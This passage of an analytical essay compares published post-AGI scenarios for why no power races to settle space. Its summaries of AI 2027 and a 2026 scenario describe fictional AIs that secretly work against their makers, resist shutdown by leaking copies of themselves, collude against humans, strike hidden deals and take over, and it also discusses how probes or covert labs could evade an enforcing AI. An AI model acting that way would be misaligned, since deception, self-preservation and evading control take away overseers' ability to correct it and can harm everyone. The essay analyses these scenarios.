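The second objection is that one bug could affect every colony at once. Using different designs would reduce that risk but increase the chance that at least one was flawed. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If every system uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that all fail. If ten designs each guard a tenth of the systems, the chance that all fail is negligible, but the chance that at least one design fails rises to nearly 10 per cent. The right choice depends on Stone's question.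 Ten designs would be safer if a rogue region could ruin only itself, but a single design would be safer if it could destroy everyone else.

Another arrangement would put two different nightwatchmen on every probe, either of which could stop a violation. Violations would then get through only if both had the flaw, which would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening if the flaws were independent. However, colonists would live with two powerful machines instead of one, and a fault in either could turn it against them.

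Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future to be far below one. With the 10²² stars that Sandberg counts within reach, the average chance of failure per system would have to be far below one in 10²². Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software could make this possible. But formal verification proves mathematically only that software does what its specification requires, so somebody must still write a specification of "astronomical suffering" that no colonist can evade.

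The third objection is that enforcement would require extensive surveillance. A nightwatchman would have to detect superweapons, interstellar launches and attempts to disable it, and it might need to watch every large industrial site in a star system. Forethought accepts that this surveillance would make the future worse for people who value privacy or self-determination, but replies that enforcement could be narrow and vary with the stakes. The nightwatchman could tolerate a little tax evasion, but would have to watch very closely for attempts to trigger vacuum decay.

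Surveillance could also be temporary. Once settlers had reached every available star and the galaxies had drifted out of contact, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off, because a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to others. Forethought argues that most lives might be lived after that point, so only a small fraction of all lives would be under surveillance. Their shutdown would end any protection against extreme suffering within each galaxy.

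Forethought would not trust any present government with such power. Its support depends on strong guarantees that the AI would enforce the narrow code and nothing else, and without them it would probably oppose the scheme. Rival powers would need the same guarantees before they accepted a common design, and each would suspect the other of building a hidden loyalty into it. They could check each other's work while both were still in the solar system.

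A single launch without a nightwatchman could defeat the scheme. Forethought warns against sending probes first and nightwatchmen later, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower one that arrived after it.

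## Do published scenarios explain why nobody expands first?

Forethought worked out who would stop a forbidden launch and how. Most others who describe the world after AGI write stories, which can leave that question out. But if the characters own machines that could settle the solar system and nobody races to do it, readers can fairly ask why.

A writer can explain the restraint in five ways, and each needs certain details to work:

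1. Nobody is left to race against. The writer must show how one actor came to control everything, and why it stays one actor once it has colonies light years apart.
2. Somebody watches the rivals and controls launches. The watcher must be able to notice the smallest probe that could win a race and stop it before it leaves, wherever people or machines live.
3. Defectors expect punishment. Somebody must be able to reach them and be willing to act, and the punishment must come soon enough for them to care about it.
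4. Nobody wants more. That must be true of everyone able to launch, including people and AIs who do not exist yet. Each must also believe it of the others, because fear can make a contented power launch.
5. Expansion is too slow or takes too many resources to be worthwhile. The rest of the story must fit. If factories double every year in one chapter, the solar system cannot be out of reach in the next.

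A scenario can also leave out why nobody expands first, which is not always a fault. A story that ends in 2035 doesn't have to cover what happens in 2100, unless its writer claims that the final arrangement will last.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one story with two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is racing a Chinese one, DeepCent. In 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is secretly working against them, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

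In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company. DeepCent's AI has also acquired goals that its makers did not intend, and the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 the United States and China sign a peace deal, and a jointly built AI called Consensus-1 replaces both. Its official purpose is to help both nations flourish, but it serves the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its robots spread through the solar system. By 2035 they have turned trillions of tons of planetary material into rings of satellites around the Sun.

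Even one trillion tonnes would give Consensus-1 a great deal of power. Spread out at Mercury's distance from the Sun, in sheets with the same mass per square metre as those in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, it would catch about 14 times as much sunlight as Earth does.

This ending passes the test easily, because only one actor is left and it can expand as it likes. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that it "has no rival". It is harder to say whether it would stay a single actor. Consensus-1 is a compromise between American and Chinese AIs whose goals differ somewhat. If it settled some stars on behalf of one parent and some on behalf of the other, and let the colonies govern themselves, it would recreate the rivalry between them. It could avoid this by copying itself faithfully. The story ends with Alpha Centauri still four light years away, so the plot doesn't depend on the answer.

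### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a series of more trustworthy AIs, one of which, Safer-4, reaches superintelligence in April 2028. That July, DeepCent's latest AI, DeepCent-2, secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it cares nothing for China. It says it wants to do research for the rest of time, colonising the stars for resources, and asks what Safer-4 will offer.

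Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 agree that Safer-4 will own most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 will own the rest. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no percentages, but a footnote compares the bargaining to a game-theoretic calculation. DeepCent-2 would let the United States overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of those resources.

Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a new one, also called Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the deal regardless of later orders or retraining. In both countries, chips that can run only Consensus-1 gradually replace the old ones. The public hears only about a peace treaty, which the same system enforces. The White House knows about the whole deal, but Beijing does not.

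Several of the five explanations don't apply here. There are two rivals, and neither has limited wants, since Safer-4 expects to help its American masters fill the universe with colonies. Expansion is not slow either, because American factories are on course to make a million robots a month by mid-2028. The peace therefore depends on surveillance and punishment. Kokotajlo and colleagues make a good case for both, because once a large majority of chips on each side run Consensus-1, neither country can attack the other without first winning a civil war against its own machines.

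That protection builds up gradually. A box in the online edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes a side that defects when Consensus-1 already runs 30 per cent of its chips. The defector must fight that 30 per cent as well as everything its adversary has. If each side began with 100 units of strength, the defector would have 70 against 130.

A much stronger side has less to fear. OpenBrain has about five times DeepCent's computing power by the end of 2027. If strength is proportional to computing power, OpenBrain would have 500 units and DeepCent 100. OpenBrain would stay stronger until Consensus-1 ran 40 per cent of OpenBrain's chips, leaving 300 units on each side. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest replacing the most important chips first, which would shorten the dangerous period. OpenBrain's side must also prefer its promised share to its chance of taking everything. If it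 valued resources in proportion to their quantity and had a five-in-six chance of winning, the "most" it was promised would have to be at least 83 per cent.

The deal also helps to prevent a race by allotting the stars before anyone reaches them. If Safer-4 owns a star no matter who lands there first, DeepCent-2 gains nothing by hurrying to it. Both could wait for better engines, and by Ord's figures they would lose almost nothing.

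But ownership matters only if somebody can enforce it at the star. On Earth, Consensus-1 is secure because the factories make only chips that run Consensus-1. A probe that lands on an asteroid light years away has to build its own chip factory, and whoever controls that factory can make chips that run anything. To prevent this, Consensus-1 would have to travel on every probe and control every factory the probe built, as Forethought's nightwatchman does. Consensus-1's orders might be broad enough to cover this, but Kokotajlo and colleagues do not describe it.

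They also leave open who would own the American share. The committee that controls the AIs has ten to twenty members, about half technology executives and half government officials. The members might hand their power to Congress or keep it. If they kept it and later quarreled, or divided the galaxies among themselves, they would become rivals. Consensus-1 enforces a treaty between Safer-4's side and DeepCent-2's side, and nothing in the story suggests that it would settle a dispute among the Americans.

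It is fair to expect the slowdown ending to explain why nobody expands first, even though its last scene takes place around 2030, because it makes claims about permanence. The AI Futures Project calls the ending a forecast, not a recommendation, and considers its technical assumptions optimistic. But it also writes that the treaty has averted war "for now, and perhaps forever, if everyone sticks to the plan", and that a committee that seized power could probably keep it indefinitely. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the group's later *AI 2040*, describe the scenario's two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. An irreversible order has to survive the settlement of the stars, but the slowdown ending reaches that subject only in its final paragraphs, when people have settled the solar system and are preparing to go further.

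### Fixed shares for three AIs

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two main changes. Three American companies are nearly tied, and Agent-4 fights back when it expects its makers to shut it down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, allies with DeepCent's AI, Deep-2, and then publishes itself on the internet, so that any government with enough computers can run it. More than a dozen start to.

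By December 2027 Iran has attacked an American company's data centre, and Russia and China are making nuclear threats. Agent-4 and Deep-2 now have their own weapons. They offer to let Elara-3, the most trustworthy of the American AIs, do as it likes with Earth if it shares the rest of the universe.

In the scenario, Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Consensus-1, which the three AIs design together, enforces the split along with a public treaty on AI arms control. Readers discussing the scenario on LessWrong also describe Consensus-1 as holding each AI to a fixed percentage of the resources in space. One reader imagines a robotic police force that would punish anyone who took too much, but the scenario has Consensus-1 act only as an "impartial arbiter" while the AIs settle other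 planets.

The 75 per cent share for Agent-4 and Deep-2 is easier to understand given what each side wants, even though the two AIs put their own chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. They care about quantity and will take risks to get it, while Elara-3 is as cautious as the people it represents. Suppose the human side values galaxies logarithmically, has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war and would keep one galaxy if it lost. It should then accept any share above about 9 per cent rather than fight. The two AIs, with 75 per cent already, would need a better than 75 per cent chance of winning everything to gain from a war. The shares therefore give both sides strong reasons to keep the peace, provided the odds do not change too much.

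The odds could change before the deal takes full effect. The treaty-compliant chips take almost a year to make. Until they are ready, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the chips still running, and hope that less than 5 per cent remains hidden. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. Even then, the three AIs are only fairly sure that they have built the sharing agreement into its goals.

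The scenario's author writes in a footnote that the deal could plausibly hold or collapse into world war, and chose to depict success largely because it was easier to model. The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it enforced a treaty on behalf of many nations, and ran into problems with both. Consensus-1 came from *AI 2027*, and the author does not know whether reusing it reflects a lack of imagination or something real about such conflicts. Its appearance in two scenarios is therefore weak evidence that rival AIs would build it.

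In this scenario, people settle the galaxies "forever foreclosed from three-fourths" of their potential, which is a stronger claim about permanence than *AI 2027* makes. For that to hold, Consensus-1 must stay stronger than every owner it polices, however much they grow. It starts with most of the chips on Earth, but Deep-2 owns half of everything else and will presumably build chip factories there. If Deep-2 began with a thousandth of Consensus-1's capacity and doubled its own every year, it would catch up in ten years unless Consensus-1 grew as well. Consensus-1 would need resources to grow, and the three shares already add up to 100 per cent.

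The AIs would also have to decide how to divide space in half. If Deep-2 took half of the sky as seen from the Sun, each owner could expand straight outwards without crossing another's territory, and nobody would gain by hurrying. But this would not evenly divide the few nearby stars, which would matter most in a race. The AIs could balance the shares exactly by dividing the stars one by one, but then every settler would have rivals for neighbours.

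### Could an AI slip a probe past Consensus-1?

A LessWrong post about interstellar conquest supposes that Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, two AIs from *AI 2027*, can neither fight a world war nor build Consensus-1. Its author expects them to race for other stars instead, and argues that the AI with more factories would do best to build a heavier fleet before launching.

The argument starts from the Daedalus design, which the author credits with a payload of 500 tonnes and a top speed of 12 per cent of light speed, or 6 per cent if it had to stop itself. A rocket's speed grows only with the logarithm of its launch mass divided by its payload, which gives these travel times to Alpha Centauri:

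| Launch mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Travel time | Time saved by doubling the mass again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54,000 tonnes | 6% | 71 years | 9 years |
| 5 million tonnes | 12% | 36 years | 2.5 years |
| 50 billion tonnes | 24% | 18 years | 8 months |

If an AI's factories double every year, it should wait another year whenever the extra mass would save more than a year of travel. If they double every few weeks, it arrives sooner by waiting even at 50 billion tonnes. An AI with more resources can therefore overtake an earlier launch, much as in Sandberg's race.

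The poorer AI's best response is to conceal which star its fleet is heading for. It may then get there first, build up its industry and send out more fleets. The author thinks the two would then split the galaxy in proportions that are hard to predict, unless one began with an overwhelming advantage or could intercept the other's ships. If travel between galaxies is possible, the author expects both AIs to fire probes at random stars in each galaxy, or at random regions where the probes could choose a star on arrival.

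Firing at random would give the weaker AI a share of a distant galaxy only if both fleets arrived at nearly the same time. If both flew at close to light speed to a galaxy as wide as the Milky Way and a billion light years away, the faster fleet could claim all of it first with a speed advantage of more than about one part in 10,000. So firing at random helps most when everyone flies at the same top speed.

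The author assumes there is no Consensus-1, so the argument doesn't contradict either ending of *AI 2027*. It still helps show how much Consensus-1 would have to do. Consensus-1 would have little trouble stopping a fleet of 50 billion tonnes, because nobody could build one secretly while it ran most of the machines. A small probe is more worrying. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that hidden data centres hardly matter, because they do research too slowly to compete with the large ones that inspectors can see. That is a good argument about a contest on Earth, where the smaller side loses, but a fugitive would only have to launch once, and a 30-gram replicator travelling at a tenth of light speed would need little energy. Consensus-1 would therefore have to stop every launch, although the treaty requires it to control only most of the chips.

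The launcher for such a probe would be enormous, so Consensus-1 would probably find it. If a probe did escape, Consensus-1 could beat it to Alpha Centauri by sending its own probe at half the speed of light at any time in the next 34 years. But it would have to know where the first probe was going, or reach every star the probe could be heading for. The treaty, as Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it, does not give Consensus-1 any right to settle stars on its own account. In the race ending it needs no such right, because it already owns everything.

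The LessWrong author is more hopeful about guarding a system that already has an owner. The author estimates that about 100 telescopes could watch an asteroid belt for arriving probes and one more could watch each planet, though the icy bodies farther out would need many more. Destroying each detected probe would probably take one nuclear explosion. If these estimates are right, Consensus-1 could protect whatever it had reached first, and the danger would be confined to stars nobody had settled yet.

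### Tegmark's coexistence worlds

Earlier writers also described humans and superintelligent machines living side by side. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) sketches twelve outcomes in a chapter that looks 10,000 years ahead. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) lists a "libertarian utopia", in which humans, human-machine hybrids and superintelligences coexist peacefully because of property rights. Math Scholar's *The future of artificial intelligence* adds that somebody must enforce those rights rigorously to keep the human and machine domains apart.

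Property rights can explain peace between neighbours who already own things, but they do not determine who may claim an empty star. If the rule is that a star belongs to whoever lands first, strong property rights make racing more attractive, because the winner can be sure of keeping it. Hanson's settlers race under such a rule. The libertarian utopia would need a way to divide the stars in advance, such as the shares in the rival-AI scenario, and an enforcer able to travel with the settlers.

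Tegmark's "egalitarian utopia" abolishes private property and guarantees everyone an income. Most people would then have little reason to race for a galaxy, since they could not own it. That may be enough to hold back people with modest wants, but someone who wanted to fill a galaxy with their own descendants would not need legal title to it, so somebody would have to stop them from leaving.

Two of the other worlds come closer to explaining why nobody expands first. In one, a benevolent AI runs society and enforces strict rules. In the other, a "gatekeeper" AI interferes as little as it can while preventing anyone from building another superintelligence. Either AI could stop a race while everyone lived within its reach. Once people settled farther away, it would need a copy of itself in every settlement, and the gatekeeper's ban on rivals would have to allow those copies.

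The question matters over a horizon of 10,000 years, because probes travelling at a tenth of light speed could go 1,000 light years in that time. Tegmark's twelve worlds mostly concern relations between people and machines, and his next chapter, *Our Cosmic Endowment*, covers the settlement of space. The worlds are therefore best read as starting points, each of which would need a further rule for expansion into space.

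### Settlers who meet a rival

A probe narrates AI researcher Richard Ngo's short story about settling a galaxy tens of millions of light years from home. In the story, millions of nearly identical probes carry out almost the same plan across the frontier of a single posthuman civilisation, so they have no reason to race one another.

Ngo also describes a way for the civilisation to stay united. After landing, each probe builds a telescope and downloads a more capable mind that its makers are broadcasting from home. One reader observed that this could keep the probes from drifting away from their makers' goals. But a probe whose goals had already changed could ignore the broadcast, and nobody would be near enough to intervene.

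The narrator's wants have no limit. It keeps launching probes for 100,000 years, by which time each has perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance of winning another galaxy. Then it receives a message from aliens whose own probes are due to arrive within a few millennia. The narrator reached the galaxy first and could try to keep it, or cheat in the negotiations. Instead it builds computers to the aliens' specifications, gives them half of the computing power, and agrees on a border with them.

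Ngo gives it two reasons to be honest. Each side has a lot to offer the other, including small improvements in technology and agreement to give up the practices the other finds most abhorrent. The aliens would also eventually detect any deception, when the records reached the far larger computers in their home galaxies after hundreds of millions of years. Under the payoffs in the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, a punishment 200 million years away deters only a defector that discounts the future by less than about 3.5 parts in a billion each year. No government is that patient, but a machine that plans journeys of 50 million light years might be.

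The story therefore gives a good explanation of why two patient civilisations might share a galaxy once they meet. It doesn't explain why they would hold back before then, and in fact both have been expanding at 99.99 per cent of light speed, in hops of about 50 million light years each. Ngo also assumes that humanity's descendants became a single actor. The other stories struggle to explain that step, though a piece of fiction about first contact doesn't need to explain it.

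### A policy scenario that stops in 2032

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios for policymakers, written at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Each has two endings, and all of them stop between 2028 and 2032. The scenarios barely mention space, though they describe Europe's new computing centres as its most ambitious industrial project since the space programme. The Centre also draws five general themes from the scenarios, including the concentration of power and the weakness of technical safeguards, but none of them concerns space.

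This omission is reasonable, because Özcan and colleagues want to show how different assumptions create different policy problems and do not claim to have found a lasting order. One ending comes close to a balance of power. After a nuclear stand-off over Taiwan, the United States and China agree to pause some of their military AI, and the European Union becomes a third power by helping to monitor the truce. But each crisis recedes only "for now", and hopes for peace depend on replacing existing chips with tamper-proof ones within two years.

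A sequel would have to deal with space fairly soon. By the end of 2029 in the fastest of the five scenarios, the United States and China have factories that can each make tens of thousands of humanoid robots a month. If those robots built anything on the Moon, inspectors stationed at data centres and chip plants would not see it.

The table sets out what each scenario offers and what it would still need if its order were to last.

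| Scenario | Why nobody races | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | No rival is left, and Consensus-1 expands alone | How it stays one actor across the stars |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Consensus-1 enforces a treaty that divides space | Enforcement on probes and in new chip factories, and an owner for the American share |
| Rival-AI scenario of 2026 | Consensus-1 enforces shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent | How the enforcer stays stronger than the owners, and what a share of space means |
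| Tegmark's libertarian utopia | Somebody enforces property rights | A rule for stars that nobody owns, and an enforcer there |
| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | One AI enforces strict rules | Control over distant colonies |
| Ngo's short story | One civilisation sends all the probes, until it meets aliens and bargains | How it became one actor, and what would stop a disloyal probe |
| Centre for Future Generations' scenarios | No explanation | Nothing yet, since they end by 2032 and claim no permanence |

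## Does AI 2040 explain why nobody grabs the galaxies?

Of the published scenarios, *AI 2040* has the fullest account of who would own the stars and who would stop anyone from taking them early. The AI Futures Project put most of that account in an epilogue and a supplement on governing space. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some writing to *AI 2040*, explains why in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The team worried that policymakers in Washington would find a discussion of how to auction galaxies too strange.

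Alexander describes a deal that should work even if each side expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. The parts that matter for space come in four stages:

1. Around 2030, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides inspect.
2. During the 2030s, they confine industry that grows with AI's help to special economic zones, which all parties monitor, and they limit how fast it grows.
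3. Around 2040, when researchers are sure that their AIs are aligned, governments give those AIs the last word on the use of force.
4. Superintelligences then help the governments agree on a division of space, which guards on the probes enforce.

### Hidden chips and legal ones

The team estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and inspectors could find many of the others through sales records. China could still hide the remaining 1.5 per cent of its stock. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project assumes a covert laboratory with the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world would then have the equivalent of 200 million and use half of them for AI research, so the laboratory would have a two-hundredth of the open researchers' computing power. Alexander reports an estimate that it would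 need more than a decade to produce a superintelligence that gave China a decisive strategic advantage.

One reader understood that most AI chips fail after about five years, so a laboratory cut off from new ones might run down well before the decade was over.

A power that wants to expand early may not need a secret superintelligence, though. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, anybody can use AIs about as good as the best human experts, as long as the AIs run in licensed data centres. A company could openly use them to design mining machines and small factories for the asteroids. Inspectors would see the work but might have no reason to object, since it would look like ordinary mining.

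The penalty for breaking the deal is also a poor fit for this kind of cheating. If the deal collapses, the two sides are supposed to destroy the data centres built since it began, so that neither can race ahead with the extra computing power. The plan puts new data centres where the other side can reach them, with Mongolia as a proposed site for American ones. A reader objected that countries rarely break such deals openly and more often interfere in ways they can deny and that are too minor to provoke retaliation. A suspicious order for lunar mining equipment, for example, probably wouldn't lead either side to destroy data centres.

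Verification also gets harder with time. Alexander expects that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AIs on the kind of hardware a university owns, and no inspector could then find them all. The team expects inspection to improve too, with lie detectors and better ways of checking data centres making everyone very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. A member of the team put the chance of lie detectors arriving while AI stays at the level of top human experts at about two-thirds. Even without them, the team thinks somebody would very probably find a laboratory of that size.

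### A speed limit on growth

Two countries with equal numbers of chips could still end up with very unequal economies. Alexander gives the example of an America that grows by 150 per cent a year and a China that grows by 100 per cent. If they started level, after ten years America's economy would be (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about nine, times the size of China's, giving it about 90 per cent of their combined output. To prevent this, the countries in *AI 2040* cap growth at one doubling a year and trade permits for computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo explained this in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise.

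The cap would have to be very exact for a race to the stars to end in a tie. If one side secretly grew by 101 per cent a year while the other kept to 100, it would have 51.2 per cent of the total after ten years. That lead would hardly matter on Earth, but in Sandberg's race between the stars, a 1 per cent advantage can be enough to win everything.

The strain would be greatest soon after 2040. The team's economic model has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s. If energy use grew as fast, humanity would be using about 2 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If energy use then doubled every year, humanity would need all of that sunlight within six years, and industry would have to slow down or leave the planet.

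Governments could extend the cap to space. If factories there doubled no more than once a year, a year's head start would give the leader only twice as many factories as its rival, and the 48 doublings needed to use up Mercury would take at least 48 years. By Ord's figures, waiting 48 years would put about 200 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies beyond reach, a tiny loss in exchange for removing most of the first-mover advantage in the solar system.

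In the scenario, the AIs instead begin an intelligence explosion soon after the handover in 2040. Alexander says this timing is only for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure it is safe. A cap on growth in space would also need inspectors, and the Outer Space Treaty gives them no right to visit collectors orbiting the Sun.

### What would the AIs refuse to do?

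Alexander divides government into a policy layer and a sovereignty layer. After the handover, presidents and party leaders still make the day-to-day decisions in the policy layer, but the AIs control the sovereignty layer. If a leader attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

It is unclear which layer a space probe belongs to. Each mining expedition to an asteroid looks like ordinary policy, but after ten a country might have a lead that nobody could close. Preventing that would require authority over launches and factories in space, as well as weapons.

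The AIs would also need a reason to refuse their own governments. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals choose them, with the AIs settling conflicts by bargaining. An AI perfectly aligned with a government that wanted more galaxies would help it get them. Alexander lists the breakdown of the deal among the dangers that the handover should end, so the AIs presumably have to be loyal to the deal as well as to their governments. *AI 2027* has a machine built to uphold a deal, Consensus-1, but Alexander describes nothing so specific for *AI 2040*.

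Fear also restrains expansion into space less than it restrains AI development. Kokotajlo contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to go off by accident and kill their owners. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on us. A government that believes this has a selfish reason to slow AI development, whatever its rival does. It has less selfish reason to hold back self-replicating probes, which, like missiles, mostly threaten other people.

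One reader doubted that fear would be enough to make governments keep to limits even on AI. If both governments are afraid, they will agree on a lower limit, but each will still gain an advantage by going slightly past it. The reply was that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would benefit from breaking them. That is true, but it is a weak basis for an agreement that has to last until the galaxies are settled.

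### Tickets to the universe

In the epilogue, people all over the world receive claims on space, which readers have called tickets, and may sell them. One reader put the value of a ticket at about a ten-billionth of everything within reach, which is two galaxies by Ord's count. The supplement adds several possible refinements:

- People might have to wait some time before they could sell, though the team finds this somewhat paternalistic.
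- Governments might release space in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on.
- A tenth of all resources might go to people who had behaved altruistically.
- Every settlement would have to respect a few universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture. The team concedes that even an advanced superintelligence might need to think hard about exactly what these cover.

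The team offers all this as an illustration. A reader asked why the delegates negotiating over space did not have their AIs work out the ideal civilisation. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that in practice people should mostly hand the problem to the AIs. The team had wanted to show in concrete detail what a solution might look like.

To enforce the division, the supplement suggests putting a nightwatchman on every probe, an idea Forethought later developed. In the passage Forethought quotes, the nightwatchman is meant to stop a colony from seizing resources "that belong to others". If governments released space in stages, nine-tenths of it would at first belong to nobody, so the rule would also have to protect unreleased galaxies.

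Probes could leave before anyone decides who owns the galaxies. A probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed takes about 10 million years longer than light to cross a billion light years. People could spend almost 10 million years after launch deciding who should own the galaxy it was heading for, and a message with their decision would still arrive before the probe. For a star 1,000 light years away, they would have ten years. This works only if the probe obeys the message, which again requires a nightwatchman that nobody on board can override.

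The schedule could not continue forever. If each interval were ten times as long as the last, the tenth share would come in ten billion years. By then, the expansion of space would have carried most of the galaxies that are reachable today too far away to reach from the Milky Way.

### Shares that match power

Kokotajlo's team worries that if people expect space to be divided by bargaining power, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for power instead of cooperating to reduce its dangers.

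The growth cap shows how strong the temptation would be. Suppose the two powers expect to divide 20 billion galaxies in proportion to their output in 2040. If one power grew by 101 per cent a year instead of 100 for a decade, it would gain about 250 million extra galaxies. If it grew by 110 per cent, it would gain 2.4 billion. Any small breach of the agreement on Earth would therefore win territory in space.

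Equal tickets remove that temptation but create another. The table shows how sure of success someone would have to be before trying to seize all 20 billion galaxies, assuming as before that they value every tenfold increase in galaxies equally and would keep one galaxy if they failed.

| Galaxies held under the agreement | Defection pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 2.5 (an equal share for each of 8 billion people) | 4% |
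| 1,000 | 29% |
| 1 million | 58% |
| 1 billion | 87% |
| 10 billion (half of everything) | 97% |

A ruler who would need a 97 per cent chance of success to risk half the universe would need only a 4 per cent chance to risk an ordinary citizen's share. Most people with small shares are no threat, because they have no chance of seizing the universe. The danger comes from people who are powerful on Earth but would get only an ordinary share of space. One reader of AI 2040 similarly objected that its deal would make the average Chinese citizen far richer but reduce the power of Xi Jinping and his inner circle, who would decide whether to sign it. Another reader replied that if the leaders refused, they would lose the race to superintelligence and might lose their power or their lives. That is a reason to sign in 2030, but they could still regret the deal in 2040.

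So dividing space according to power encourages people to gather power beforehand, while ignoring power gives the powerful a reason to overturn the division. Equal tickets are safe only if the powerful can no longer use force, so the handover to the AIs has to succeed before space is divided. If the handover only partly worked, the governments could reduce the risk somewhat by giving powerful people larger shares, but they would have to fix those shares early, before anyone could increase their share by gaining power.

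The tenth of the galaxies reserved for altruists has its own problems. If a billion people qualified, each would get two extra galaxies, which might not change anybody's behaviour. If only a million qualified, each would get 2,000, and many people would pretend to be altruists. A critic on LessWrong, whose main objection concerns inequality, thinks any such scheme would be unusually easy to game.

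### A permanent underclass with galaxies

In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander summarises an argument that inequality could freeze after superintelligence. AIs would do all the work, including founding companies, so nobody could get rich by working. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn about the same return, so everyone would keep the same share of total wealth.

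The LessWrong critic objects that the epilogue would extend this frozen inequality to the galaxies. Since people may exchange their tickets for assets on Earth, those who are rich when AGI arrives could buy up most of the universe. The epilogue treats this as a tolerable flaw in a very good outcome, because even the poorest would be rich by the standards of 2026. The critic replies that a galaxy's useful energy can ultimately be turned into years of life, and that people don't tire of extra years as they do of bigger houses. Someone with 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The critic also worries that politicians will forget the qualification and remember only that an underclass is acceptable. Another worry is that people who expect wealth to freeze will take reckless risks now to get rich in time.

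This criticism comes from a sympathetic reader, who ranks the future in *AI 2040* among the best 5 per cent of possible futures.

It isn't certain that many people would sell. The reader who valued the tickets at a ten-billionth of everything doubted there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, even of those with only a mild interest in their galaxies. In the scenario, a dividend paid to every citizen reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, so few would need the cash. According to *On Owning Galaxies*, expecting property rights to survive superintelligence at all shows a lack of imagination. A commenter on that essay argued that their survival is one of several possibilities, since AIs might keep following the rules that companies write for them.

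The critic's first remedy is to bar people from selling their shares, pledging them as security or leasing them for a thousand years. American law already stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits, and many countries ban the sale of organs. Restricting the shares would prevent a repeat of Russia's voucher sales in the 1990s, but it would also block bargains that both sides wanted.

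A ban on selling galaxies would seriously hurt efforts to keep the peace, because it would remove the peaceful alternative to seizing them. Anyone who wanted a third galaxy would have to break the law. The nightwatchmen would also have to look for disguised sales in private contracts, which would need far more surveillance than watching for launches. The critic doubts that unsold shares would lie idle, since people could at least mine them and send the output home. That might work for a nearby star, but the first cargo from a galaxy a billion light years away would take at least two billion years to arrive, counting the outward journey.

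The second remedy is to leave most of space unassigned. The critic would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, then use later competitions or civic processes to allocate each further 1,000-light-year shell. At Sandberg's stellar density, the first allocation would cover about 17 million stars. Each round could correct mistakes made in the one before, and somebody born poor could still hope for a share in a later round. Repeated rounds might also discourage defection, because a power that cheated in the first could lose its place in all the others.

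Another reader replied that people could break the process by copying themselves. If later rounds gave everybody an equal share, someone who doubled their copies each year would have more than 8 billion after 33 years, more than the number of people alive today. The critic suggested counting all the copies of a person as one. People might then raise children, biological or artificial, to be loyal to them without being copies, which the critic thinks would probably violate the epilogue's universal rights. It would be simpler to list the families or founding groups now and give each the same share in every round, however many members it had. That would remove the reward for multiplying, but it would also fix the list of heirs permanently, which is rather close to what the critic wanted to avoid.

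Distance is another problem, because the people who settled the first shell could reach the second before anyone who left from Earth. If they all voted on each allocation, the voting would also fall behind the frontier, since a ballot would take two million years to cross a settled region a million light years in radius. Officials on Earth could avoid this by assigning the distant shells early, but that would leave fewer rounds for correcting mistakes.

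An unequal division would give its losers a motive to defect, but most would lack the means. One LessWrong reader imagined an exception, in which small countries facing permanent powerlessness build weapons able to destroy the biosphere and threaten to use them if the United States and China lock in their advantage. The superintelligences won't accept even a 5 to 10 per cent risk of extinction, so they include those countries in the deal. In Alexander's summary, other countries already receive data centres, access to AI and part of the new wealth, though hardly any vote. Alexander calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, but it would be necessary if a small country could build such a weapon.

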